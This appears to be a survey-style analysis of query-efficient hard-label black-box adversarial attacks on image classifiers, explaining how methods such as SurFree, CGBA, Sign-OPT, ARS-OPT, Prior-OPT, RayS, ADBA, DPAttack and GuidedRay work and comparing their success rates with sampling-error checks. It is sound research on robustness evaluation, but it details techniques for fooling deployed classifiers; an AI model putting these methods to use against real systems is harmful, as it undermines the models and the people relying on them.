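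GeoDA relies mainly on its latest gradient estimate, so gains from earlier iterations don't accumulate. HSJA builds on earlier steps but sets their length by a fixed rule, d/√t in iteration t. If the estimate is perpendicular to u and its cosine with the normal is c, the best step on a flat boundary has length cd²/r, which the attacker can't calculate without knowing r.

On a boundary that is flat everywhere, HSJA's step-size rule happens to be nearly optimal for the first five updates. On a real boundary, the distortion falls more slowly, but the rule keeps shortening the steps. Suppose the distortion is still 10 when HSJA begins its sixth update, and the boundary from there on is flat and lies 0.1 from the original image. HSJA's step of 4.1 would reduce the distortion to about 4.7, while the best step, 32, would reduce it to 3.0. A search on the circle finds the same point as the best step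 without knowing r or c.

CGBA, an attack by Reza and colleagues, makes it possible to separate the effect of SurFree's circular search from that of its random directions. CGBA also searches along a circle, but in the plane of u and an estimated normal. Its estimates of the normal start with 30 queries each. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* describes the choice of plane as the only difference between the two searches. The table gives median ℓ2 distortions on CIFAR-10 for two networks, with 1,000 images each. All the attacks worked in the full pixel space on this dataset.

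| Network | Queries | HSJA | SurFree | CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 1,000 | 0.531 | 0.428 | 0.409 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 5,000 | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.184 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 20,000 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| WRN40 | 1,000 | 0.739 | 0.493 | 0.498 |
| WRN40 | 5,000 | 0.206 | 0.187 | 0.167 |
| WRN40 | 20,000 | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.115 |

HSJA and CGBA both estimate the normal, but at 1,000 queries HSJA's distortion is far higher than SurFree's, while CGBA's is about the same. Much of HSJA's early deficit must therefore come from how it uses its estimates or from its larger default batches, not from estimation itself. The table is also evidence against the flat-boundary calculation, which would give SurFree about 1.6 times CGBA's distortion. At 1,000 queries the two differ by at most 5%, and on WRN40 SurFree's distortion is lower.

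Reza and colleagues say CGBA disproves the claim that skipping the gradient estimate saves queries. Their comparison on ImageNet mostly supports them. They gave SurFree and CGBA low-frequency subspaces of equal size and attacked 100 images. The dimensions in the table are calculated from their reduction factors.

| Dimensions | SurFree, 1,000 queries | CGBA, 1,000 queries | SurFree, 10,000 queries | CGBA, 10,000 queries |
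|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84,672 | 8.93 | 10.49 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 37,632 | 8.44 | 7.02 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 9,408 | 9.88 | 5.29 | 1.71 | 0.88 |
| 2,352 | 9.29 | 4.72 | 1.73 | 1.05 |
| about 1,000 | 10.42 | 4.81 | 1.71 | 1.41 |

SurFree was ahead only in the largest space and at the smaller budget. In the 9,408-dimensional space, CGBA's distortion was about half of SurFree's at both budgets. So an attacker with about 1,000 queries and no good subspace may do better without gradient estimates, but with a suitable subspace the estimates are worth the queries they use.

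It is unclear why SurFree gained nothing from the smaller spaces. If the boundary is flat, restricting the search to a good subspace should multiply the gain from a single direction and the gain from a large batch by the same factor. With only 100 test images, the small differences among SurFree's own results may be noise, but CGBA's distortion at 1,000 queries fell by more than half over the same range.

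CGBA can work with inaccurate estimates of the normal. On CIFAR-10, *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* measured an angle between the estimated normal and the normal within the search plane of about 48° with an initial batch of 10 and 38° with 40. A straight search along such an estimate, as in GeoDA, can land far from the best point. CGBA's circular search corrects the angle within the plane, so the estimate only has to point roughly towards the misclassified side.

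### When the search converges

Maho and colleagues show that, for a flat boundary, SurFree reaches the nearest misclassified image after trying a complete set of perpendicular directions. This agrees with the formula above, where (r/d)² reaches 1 after about D directions. An MNIST image has 784 values, so 5,000 queries cover about 700 of the 783 directions. For ImageNet in the full pixel space, a complete pass would take about a million queries, roughly as many as the Boundary Attack needed, and even reaching twice the minimum distortion would take about 260,000.

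If the boundary is curved, one pass isn't enough. Maho and colleagues treat SurFree as a form of coordinate descent, which minimises a function along one direction at a time. They cite Nesterov's 2012 analysis and state that repeated passes lead to a local minimum if the boundary is smooth and convex. According to that analysis, random coordinate descent converges on average at essentially the same rate as gradient descent does in the worst case. They weigh this against the extra queries needed to estimate a gradient from labels alone, and leave the question of which matters more for further study.

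The guarantee requires convexity, a strict condition that the saddle-shaped boundaries measured by Paiton and colleagues don't meet. The attack may still work well on such boundaries.

The boundary's curvature matters more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* estimated it in CGBA's search planes on ImageNet, using the current distortion as the unit of length. For distortions below 40, the mean logarithm of the curvature was between −0.89 and 0.12 for untargeted attacks and between 2.23 and 3.24 for targeted ones. If these are natural logarithms, the typical radius of curvature was about one to two and a half times the distortion in untargeted attacks, but only 4% to 11% of it in targeted ones. For small angles, a straight line is therefore a tolerable model of the boundary in untargeted attacks but a poor one in targeted attacks.

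SurFree can start from an image of a chosen class, so the procedure would allow a targeted attack. However, Maho and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and Reza and colleagues list SurFree as supporting only those.

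## Ray search and later geometric attacks

HSJA, GeoDA, QEBA and SurFree all keep a misclassified image and try to bring it closer to the original image x. In a ray search, the attacker keeps only a direction θ and asks how far x has to move along it before the label changes. That distance is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ is misclassified,

and it is infinite if the ray never leaves the correct class. The smallest value of g over all directions is the minimum distortion, so the attack becomes a search for the direction that minimises g. For a targeted attack, "misclassified" becomes "labelled t".

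Unlike the label, g normally changes gradually as the direction turns. Ma and colleagues explain that this lets the attacker use standard optimisation methods, which follow a slope downhill.

### Comparing two directions with one query

The classifier never returns g(θ), so the attacker has to find it by binary search along the ray. OPT, the attack by Cheng and colleagues that Chen and colleagues compared with HSJA, estimates the slope of g from differences of the form

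[g(θ + σu) − g(θ)] / σ,

where u is a random direction and σ a small number. Every new direction requires another binary search, and a precise one. In the earlier flat-boundary example, with g(θ) = 39 and a shortest distance of 0.1, turning θ by σ = 0.001 changes g by about 0.04. Measuring that change to within a tenth takes about 14 queries if the search covers the whole line.

Sign-OPT (2020), also by Cheng and colleagues, needs only the sign of the difference, and one query is enough for that. The attacker goes the known distance g(θ) in the new direction and submits the image

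x + g(θ) · (θ + σu) / ‖θ + σu‖.

If the label is wrong, the boundary in the new direction is no farther away than in the old one. If the label is correct, the attack counts the new direction as worse, which can be a mistake because the ray may have crossed a thin misclassified region and returned to the correct class.

Sign-OPT typically tests 200 random directions this way, adds them up with their signs to estimate the gradient of g, and moves θ downhill. Ma and colleagues prove that, for q perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is the same as for q perpendicular perturbations around a boundary point. With 200 directions on ImageNet, the cosine is about 0.029.

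The match arises because Sign-OPT and HSJA submit almost the same images. Both add a small perturbation to b, the boundary point in direction θ, but Sign-OPT keeps its test image at the same distance from x as b. HSJA's binary search back to x also follows a ray, whose direction is the old one plus a multiple of the gradient estimate. HSJA sets that multiple by a formula, whereas Sign-OPT uses queries to find a good one. In tests by Ma and colleagues on a vision transformer (ViT), Sign-OPT did worse than HSJA at 2,000 queries but better at 10,000.

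### Triangle Attack, CGBA and TtBA

Triangle Attack (2022) follows SurFree in estimating no gradient. The original image, the current misclassified image and the next candidate form a triangle in a plane of low-frequency patterns. Let d be the current distortion, φ the angle at x between the old and new directions, and β the angle at the candidate. By the law of sines, the new distortion is

d′ = d · sin(φ + β) / sin β.

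With β = 90°, this is d cos φ, the distance on SurFree's circle. Other values of β give candidates inside or outside the circle. For d = 20 and φ = 20°, the distortion is 17.6 at β = 100°, 18.8 at 90° and still 20 at 80°. The candidate is closer to x than the current image whenever φ + 2β exceeds 180°.

Triangle Attack also omits the step that returns the image to the boundary. In the ℓ2 comparison by Ma and colleagues, its mean distortion after 2,000 queries was 25.9 on Inception-v4 and 12.1 on a ViT, while SurFree's was 38.5 and 19.0.

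CGBA (2023), by contrast, estimates a normal vector to choose a plane, then searches half of SurFree's circle in that plane. Reza and colleagues developed CGBA-H, a variant for targeted attacks.

TtBA (2025) also estimates a normal vector. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), TtBA combines the current direction with the estimated normal by a "two-third" rule and uses the boundary's curvature to detect and escape local optima. Any such combination lies in the plane spanned by the two directions, which CGBA also searches. Some attacks labelled "geometric" therefore now use a gradient estimate.

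### Accelerated ray search without a surrogate (ℓ2)

ARS-OPT (December 2025) keeps Sign-OPT's gradient estimate largely unchanged but uses it differently. It adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which measures the slope slightly ahead of the current position. The attack keeps two directions, θ (the current best guess) and m (which accumulates past steps).

1. Mix θ and m to get a lookahead direction, and find the boundary along it.
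2. Test random directions around the lookahead direction with one query each, and add them up with their signs to get a vector v.
3. Measure by binary search how quickly g changes along v.
4. Set the new θ by a short step from the lookahead direction, and move m by a rescaled version of the same estimate.

The rescaling corrects for the fact that v contains only a small part of the gradient. With 200 random directions on ImageNet, the estimate averages about 1/1,180 of the true gradient. Multiplying by 1,180 makes it correct on average, as the convergence proof requires, though any single estimate is still very noisy.

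*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* proves that the excess distortion of an idealised version of its attack shrinks as 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex. The convexity assumption can't hold literally, because g depends only on the direction of θ, and a convex function with that property must be constant. The theorem explains why acceleration might help but doesn't guarantee a faster attack.

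The table gives mean ℓ2 distortions on 1,000 ImageNet images for attacks without a surrogate. The last three attacks draw their directions from a subspace, which has 9,408 dimensions for ARS-OPT-S. Inception-v4 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels and the Swin Transformer takes images of 224 × 224, so their distortions are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, untargeted, 2,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
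|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 | 9.25 | 8.91 |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 | 11.56 | 10.83 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |

Acceleration mainly helped in targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT's targeted distortion was 22% lower than Sign-OPT's on Inception-v4 and 65% lower on Swin. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, however, ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards.

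The subspace mattered more than the acceleration in most columns. QEBA, from 2020, beat ARS-OPT-S at every query budget in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, while ARS-OPT-S was clearly ahead on Swin. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, AHA, which uses its past queries to choose new ones, came closest to ARS-OPT-S, with 8.12 against 7.38.

In untargeted attacks on the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% of images with 10,000 queries and Sign-OPT on 19.4%. After 2,000 queries, the rates were 16.2% and 15.2%, so most of the gain from acceleration came after that. The distortion threshold for success was √(0.001·D), or 12.3 for a 224 × 224 image.

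### Ray search with surrogate models (ℓ2)

Prior-OPT (2025), by Ma and colleagues, adds directions from surrogate models to Sign-OPT's random ones. The ideal direction would be the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance g, but g is found by binary search, which can't be differentiated. The attack instead finds the surrogate's boundary along θ, which uses no queries to the target, and takes the gradient of the surrogate's margin there. The margin is zero at the boundary, so when turning θ changes the margin, the boundary distance has to shift to bring it back to zero. The gradient of the margin with respect to θ is therefore proportional to the gradient of g.

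The attack then has to weight the surrogate's direction against the random ones. The simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, gives every direction a weight of plus or minus 1, so it makes poor use of a good surrogate. Even if the surrogate's direction matched the true gradient exactly, the final estimate from q directions would have a cosine similarity of only 1/√q with that gradient, or about 0.07 for q = 200.

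Prior-OPT first combines the random directions into a single vector, with one query each. It then measures by binary search how quickly g changes along that vector and along each surrogate direction, and uses the measured slopes as weights. If α is the cosine between one surrogate's direction and the true gradient, the expected squared cosine of the estimate is about

α² + (1 − α²)(2/π)q/D.

The first term comes from the surrogate and the second from the random directions. For α = 0.1 and 200 directions on ImageNet, Prior-OPT would reach a cosine of about 0.104, compared with 0.036 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.029 for Sign-OPT. Prior-OPT needs only a few more binary searches to do this, and it gives a useless surrogate a small weight.

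PARS-OPT applies the same estimate at ARS-OPT's lookahead direction. The following table gives mean ℓ2 distortions for untargeted attacks with surrogates, from the same test as the previous table. The surrogates were Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception for Inception-v4, and ResNet-50 and ConViT for Swin. Attacks with one surrogate used the first model in each pair.

| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
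|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQBA | 1 | 19.03 | 7.42 | 20.40 | 7.56 |
| Prior-OPT | 1 | 18.13 | 4.03 | 39.45 | 9.62 |
| Prior-OPT | 2 | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT | 1 | 14.02 | 3.82 | 29.26 | 5.01 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

With two surrogates, PARS-OPT had the lowest distortion in every column, although its lead over Prior-OPT on Inception-v4 was nearly gone by 10,000 queries. On CLIP, with ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates, PARS-OPT succeeded on 78.8% of images within 10,000 queries and Prior-OPT on 73.4%. At 2,000 queries, Prior-OPT was slightly ahead, at 50.1% to 48.7%.

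Surrogates helped more when they closely resembled the target. Against Swin, a transformer, Prior-OPT with only ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as a surrogate ended at a distortion of 9.62, hardly better than Sign-OPT's 9.90. Adding ConViT, also a transformer, halved the distortion. With five surrogates, four of them transformers, Ma and colleagues reduced it to 2.58.

A good subspace can help an attack as much as a surrogate. At 2,000 queries, CGBA-H without a surrogate had lower distortion on both networks than Prior-OPT with one. Ma and colleagues' comparison of Prior-OPT with 11 attacks doesn't show this because it didn't include QEBA or CGBA.

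Surrogates were less useful in targeted attacks. A ray that reaches class t on the target model may reach a different class on the surrogate, so Prior-OPT has to choose a substitute class for the surrogate. After 20,000 queries in targeted attacks on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT reached distortions of 17.98 and 12.32 with two surrogates, while ARS-OPT-S reached 7.38 without any.

### RayS and ADBA: flipping signs (ℓ∞)

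Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, and strong perturbations often use the full amount everywhere. RayS, which Chen and Gu introduced in 2020, therefore searches only among sign patterns. A pattern d assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel value of the image x, and x + r·d changes every value by r, apart from clipping at black and white. RayS supports only untargeted ℓ∞ attacks and does not estimate gradients.

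The search starts with a pattern of all +1s. RayS divides it into two blocks, flips the signs in one block at a time and keeps a flip if it reduces the distance to the boundary. It then repeats this with 4 blocks, 8 blocks and so on. RayS can reject a flip that doesn't help with one query at the current best distance, as in Sign-OPT's test, but it needs a binary search to find the new distance after each successful flip. Trying every block at each stage from 2 to 256 blocks takes 510 flips. At 256 blocks, each block contains 588 values, or about two and a half rows of one colour channel if the program stores the image row by row.

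In 2025, Wang, Zuo and colleagues showed in *ADBA* that most of those binary searches are unnecessary. To choose the better of two patterns, the attacker only needs a distance at which one fools the classifier and the other doesn't. ADBA flips each of two neighbouring blocks separately to make two patterns, then tests both at the current distance. If both fail, it keeps the old pattern. If both succeed, it tries shorter distances until only one succeeds.

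Suppose the current distance is 0.2 and both patterns succeed there. ADBA tests both at 0.1, where they fail, and then at 0.15, where only the second succeeds. It keeps the second pattern and records 0.15 as its distance, after six queries. The true boundary may be closer, but the attack only needs to reduce the recorded distance to ε.

A variant, ADBA-md, chooses the test distance from a fitted distribution of boundary distances. If a fraction a of that distribution lies below the test distance, and the two patterns are independent, exactly one pattern succeeds with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability is highest, at ½, when the test distance is the median. A comparison then takes an average of two rounds, or four queries, while a binary search in RayS takes about ten. Wang and colleagues measured averages of 3.4 to 3.9 queries per iteration, but these include iterations that end after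 two queries because both patterns fail, so they don't test the formula directly.

They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images on each of six ImageNet networks, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.5% of images with an average of 686 queries per success, and RayS on 98.8% with an average of 1,244. On ViT-B/32, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.7% with an average of 629, and RayS on 98.8% with an average of 1,005. With only 1,000 queries, the two versions of ADBA succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%. HSJA succeeded on only 12.7% on ResNet-50 with the full budget, far less than expected from Chen and colleagues' own ℓ∞ results, so RayS is the more informative baseline.

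These rates look high next to the ℓ2 results partly because the threshold allows a large ℓ2 distortion. Changing all 150,528 values by 0.05 gives a distortion of 19.4. If the boundary were flat and 0.1 away, a perturbation of that length would cross it even if the cosine of its angle to the normal were only 0.005, about twice the typical value for a random direction. Real boundaries are harder to cross, but a sign search still doesn't need an accurate direction to meet this threshold.

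### DPAttack: starting from the image's own frequencies (ℓ∞)

RayS and ADBA both start from the all-+1 pattern, which brightens the whole picture. DPAttack, from January 2026, builds a better starting pattern without queries. It divides the image into small blocks and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. It then draws random noise with the same variation at each frequency, converts the noise back into pixels and keeps only the signs.

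Liu and colleagues base their starting pattern on a correlation between how much a frequency varies in clean images and how sensitive networks are to noise at that frequency. The correlation is strong on ViT-B/32 (0.81 to 0.93), but on ResNet-50 it is only 0.03 for brightness, the channel to which networks are most sensitive. The pattern still works well on ResNet-50, where its average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.078, compared with 0.35 for ADBA's start and 0.52 for RayS's.

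DPAttack then flips signs much as ADBA does, but its blocks follow the starting pattern. It treats each run of equal signs as one unit, so a flip never splits a run. With blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, an ImageNet picture has about 11,000 such units instead of 150,528 separate values. The attack also stores a pattern that succeeded alone and compares it with later ones. It does not estimate a gradient, though Liu and colleagues prove that searches like RayS move towards the gradient's signs if they choose their blocks well.

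The table gives untargeted success rates on ResNet-50 for ε = 0.05. DPAttack spends about 15 of its queries on choosing a block size.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TtBA | 0.0% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

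DPAttack's lead over ADBA was 32.5 percentage points at 50 queries and 4 points at 1,000. The test used only 200 images, and some of the other attacks' success rates fell by several points when the budget rose, so the 4-point lead could be noise. A version of DPAttack with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of images after ten queries.

DPAttack's starting pattern and its blocks depend on each other. In a 500-query test on a ViT, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images when it started from the all-+1 pattern and on 77.0% when it started from DPAttack's pattern. With both DPAttack's pattern and its blocks, the rate rose to 85.5%.

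DPAttack's advantage was smaller on an adversarially trained WideResNet. With 1,000 queries on ImageNet, it succeeded on 48.5% of images (50.5% with a fixed block size), compared with 45.0% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS.

### GuidedRay: finding the target class (ℓ∞)

A targeted sign search can fail before it starts reducing distance, because flipping blocks of the all-+1 pattern may never produce an image of the chosen class. RayS found no working direction for any of 1,000 ImageNet images in up to 10,000 queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) concentrates on finding this first direction. The attack uses no surrogate or gradient estimate, but it needs at least one photograph of the target class.

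GuidedRay randomly alters the photograph by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. It takes the signs of the difference between the altered photograph and x as a candidate pattern, then tests the pattern with a single query at the same ℓ2 distance from x as the altered photograph. If the classifier returns the target class, GuidedRay measures the distance by binary search and continues with RayS's block flips. Otherwise it discards the pattern, even though another distance might have worked, and tries a new one.

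Varying the candidates helps because near-copies tend to fail together. On CIFAR-10, sets of 200 very similar candidates contained a working pattern in 73% of trials, compared with 98% for the most varied sets. Starting RayS directly from one photograph's signs improved results only modestly on CIFAR-100.

The table compares GuidedRay, using one photograph, with the strongest of five other attacks at each budget. Bounce is a 2024 attack that estimates the normal vector.

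| Victim model | ε | GuidedRay, 1,000 queries | Strongest baseline | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 31.3% | 14.1% (RayS) | 81.0% | 69.5% (Bounce) |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 5.3% | 1.8% (Bounce) | 30.4% | 26.1% (Bounce) |
| DenseNet-121 on ImageNet | 0.2 | 24.6% | 18.3% (HSJA) | 40.2% | 35.5% (HSJA) |

The ImageNet threshold is very loose. It allows every pixel value to change by up to 51 grey levels, which permits an ℓ2 distortion of up to 78. Targeted HSJA's median ℓ2 distortion in Chen and colleagues' test was already 72 after 1,000 queries. The ImageNet rates therefore show that GuidedRay can reach the target class, but provide little evidence about whether it can do so with a change that people would overlook.

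Finding a direction remains the main obstacle. With one photograph, GuidedRay found a working pattern for 42.0% of ImageNet images within 10,000 queries, only slightly more than the 40.2% at 5,000. With ten photographs, it found a working pattern for 75.1%. Using 30 photographs raised the success rate at 5,000 queries to 77.4%, a much larger gain than the 4.7-point difference between GuidedRay and HSJA. Yuan and colleagues also report that the one-query test accepts 47.2% of patterns taken directly from ImageNet photographs. This is hard to reconcile with the 42.0%, since a single test would succeed more often than thousands of attempts.

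GuidedRay's advantage over RayS is smaller in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 28.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 49.5% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 23.0% and 45.3% for RayS. On the same ImageNet network as before, with ε = 0.03, the two were about equal. Both succeeded on 67.6% of images after 1,000 queries, and after 5,000 GuidedRay reached 93.9% and RayS 93.4%. Adversarial training hindered the targeted version far more. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, GuidedRay's success rate after 5,000 queries was 5.7%, compared with 81.0% without adversarial training, although no other attack in the test exceeded 1.3%.

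## Success rate against target distortion and query budget on ImageNet

In 2021, Maho and colleagues compared HSJA, GeoDA, QEBA and SurFree on the same ImageNet images, showing how success rate varies with the distortion limit at budgets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 queries. They also designed SurFree, so its lead over the other three needs a closer look than usual.

### How they ran the comparison

The target was a pre-trained ResNet-18 that classifies 69.76% of ImageNet images correctly. Maho and colleagues picked 350 correctly classified images at random from the validation set and ran untargeted attacks on them. For each image, all four attacks started from the same misclassified image, so none had an easier start.

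GeoDA and QEBA were run with their authors' code and default settings, and HSJA was taken from Foolbox. HSJA was tried with initial gradient batches of 10 and 100, but the table of success rates has only one column for HSJA and doesn't indicate which batch size it is for.

SurFree had a tuning advantage because Maho and colleagues chose its frequency patterns by testing them on ImageNet, while GeoDA and QEBA ran with their default settings. The untargeted test may also suit QEBA less well, since its developers concentrated on targeted attacks.

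The table gives S(d_t, K), the share of the 350 images on which each attack reached the target distortion d_t within a budget of K queries. Target distortions of 30, 10 and 5 correspond to average changes of about 20, 7 and 3 grey levels per pixel value.

| Target distortion | Queries | HSJA | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 500 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
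| 30 | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

SurFree has the highest success rate in every row. Its rate of 0.57 with 1,000 queries and a distortion of 10 would cut the network's accuracy from 69.8% to 30.0% if the attacker altered every image.

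### Reading the table at a fixed budget

With 2,000 queries and a target distortion of 30, all four attacks succeed on 96% to 99% of images, so the choice of attack hardly matters. The differences show at a stricter target of 5, where success rates range from 13% to 50% with the same budget.

A distortion target can also be too strict to separate the attacks at a given budget. With 500 queries, the gap in success rate between the best and worst attack is 0.34 at a target of 30 but only 0.16 at a target of 5, which few runs of any attack reach. The gap is widest at a target of 10 with 1,000 queries and at 5 with 2,000, so the target that best separates the attacks gets smaller as the budget grows.

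HSJA's rank depends especially strongly on the target distortion. With 2,000 queries, it ranks second at a target of 30, with a success rate of 0.98, but a distant last at a target of 5. It almost always reduced the distortion below 30 but rarely below 5, so its final distortion was between 5 and 30 on 85% of the images, compared with 49% for SurFree.

The shape of the whole curve matters when researchers want to condense it into one number. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *RoBIC*, a benchmark of classifier robustness, found that accuracy under attack typically falls exponentially as the permitted distortion d rises. For images that the network initially gets right, this means

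S(d) = 1 − 2^(−d/h),

where h is the half-distortion, at which accuracy has dropped to half its original value.

SurFree's results at 2,000 queries follow this formula closely. With h = 5, the formula gives success rates of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.98 at distortions of 5, 10 and 30, and the measured rates are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.99. HSJA's results don't follow it. The value of h that matches HSJA's 0.40 at a distortion of 10 gives 0.23 at 5 and 0.78 at 30, but the measured rates are 0.13 and 0.98. One number can summarise an attack that has made most of its progress, but describing an attack still far from finished takes at least two or three points on the curve.

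Some newer work sets the threshold relative to the starting distance. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) plots the share of image pairs whose distance falls by various percentages within 500 queries. This suits targeted attacks, which can start at very different distances, but it gives less information about how visible the result is. For example, a 75% reduction from a distance of 80 still leaves a distortion of 20.

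### Reading it at a fixed target

The same table also gives the number of queries needed for a given result. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a platform for testing numerical optimisation methods, argue that methods are better compared by this number. Needing a quarter of the queries means the same thing at any stage of a search, whereas halving the distortion may be easy at one stage and very hard at another.

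SurFree had a higher success rate with 500 queries than HSJA had with 2,000, at target distortions of both 10 and 5. At a target of 10, SurFree succeeded on 44% of images and HSJA on 40%. At a target of 5, the rates were 23% and 13%.

When an attack never reaches the target distortion on some images, its query count for those images is undefined, which complicates comparison at a fixed target. The number of queries needed to reach the target on half the images is still defined if the success rate reaches 0.5. The next table gives estimates of this number, assuming that the success rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget between measured points.

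| Target distortion | HSJA | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | under 500 | under 500 | under 500 | under 500 |
| 10 | over 2,000 | about 950 | about 1,130 | about 690 |
| 5 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | about 2,000 |

The estimates for GeoDA and QEBA are rough because their distortion drops in steps. Even so, the table shows that the number of queries rises steeply as the target distortion gets smaller. SurFree needs about three times as many queries to reach a distortion of 5 on half the images as it does to reach 10.

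SurFree's advantage over QEBA in queries shrinks as the budget grows. On the same assumption, at a target distortion of 10, SurFree needs about 560 queries to match the success rate QEBA reaches with 1,000, or 44% fewer. To match QEBA's rate at 2,000 queries, it needs about 1,680, or 16% fewer.

### Where GeoDA and QEBA change places

With 500 queries, GeoDA has a higher success rate than QEBA at a target distortion of 30 (0.79 to 0.71), but a lower one at 10 (0.25 to 0.32). With 1,000 queries, GeoDA leads at both 30 and 10, and QEBA leads only at 5 (0.30 to 0.21). With 2,000 queries, the two are nearly equal at 30 and 10, and QEBA still leads at 5.

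QEBA's distortions vary more across images than GeoDA's. After 1,000 queries, QEBA had more images below a distortion of 5, but also more above 30 (12% compared with 7%). This is probably because GeoDA restarts from the original image in every iteration, while QEBA's result depends more on its starting point.

### Sampling error with 350 images

A success rate from 350 images is an estimate of the rate on ImageNet as a whole. Its standard error is

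SE = √(S(1 − S)/N),

which is 0.027 for S = 0.5 and N = 350. A rate of 0.50 therefore has a 95% range of about 0.45 to 0.55. Near the ends of the scale the error is smaller, for example 0.005 at a rate of 0.99.

One can compare two attacks by dividing the difference between their success rates by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains for tests of language models. If the attacks were equally good and their results independent, this ratio would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 5% of the time. The table gives SurFree's lead over the second-best attack in each case, with the ratio in brackets.

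| Target distortion | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.11 over GeoDA (4.1) | 0.03 over GeoDA (1.7) | 0.01 over HSJA (1.1) |
| 10 | 0.12 over QEBA (3.3) | 0.05 over GeoDA (1.3) | 0.03 over GeoDA (0.9) |
| 5 | 0.06 over QEBA (2.0) | 0.01 over QEBA (0.3) | 0.03 over QEBA (0.8) |

With 500 queries, SurFree's lead over the runner-up is larger than chance would readily explain at targets of 30 and 10, and borderline at 5. With 1,000 or 2,000 queries, none of its leads is large enough to rule out chance, and 0.31 against 0.30 is a tie. Maho and colleagues conclude that SurFree is the best attack for any target distortion up to 2,000 queries, but by this calculation their success rates firmly support that only for the smallest budget. SurFree's lead over HSJA, however, is well beyond chance everywhere except at a target of 30 with 2,000 queries.

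SurFree has the highest success rate in all nine cases, but this is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. All nine cases use the same 350 images, and an image that meets a distortion target within 500 queries also counts as a success at 1,000 and 2,000.

The evidence is stronger that GeoDA leads at larger distortion targets and QEBA at smaller ones. With 500 queries, the ratio is 2.5 for GeoDA's lead at a target of 30 and 2.1 for QEBA's lead at 10. With 1,000 queries, it is 2.3 for GeoDA's lead at 30 and 2.7 for QEBA's lead at 5.

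More images would help, but small gaps need very large samples. A gap of 0.05 between success rates near 0.5 would reach 1.96 times its standard error with about 760 images, and a gap of 0.03 with about 2,100. The gap between 0.31 and 0.30 would take about 16,000. Larger samples also can't correct for the choice of network. For instance, Ma and colleagues found that GeoDA's mean distortion after 2,000 queries was well below SurFree's, at 20.1 against 38.5 on Inception-v4 and 12.9 against 19.0 on a ViT.

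### What a paired test would need

The two attacks faced the same images from the same starting points, which the calculation above ignores but a paired test can take into account. If both attacks tend to succeed and fail on the same images, subtracting one success rate from the other cancels much of the sampling error.

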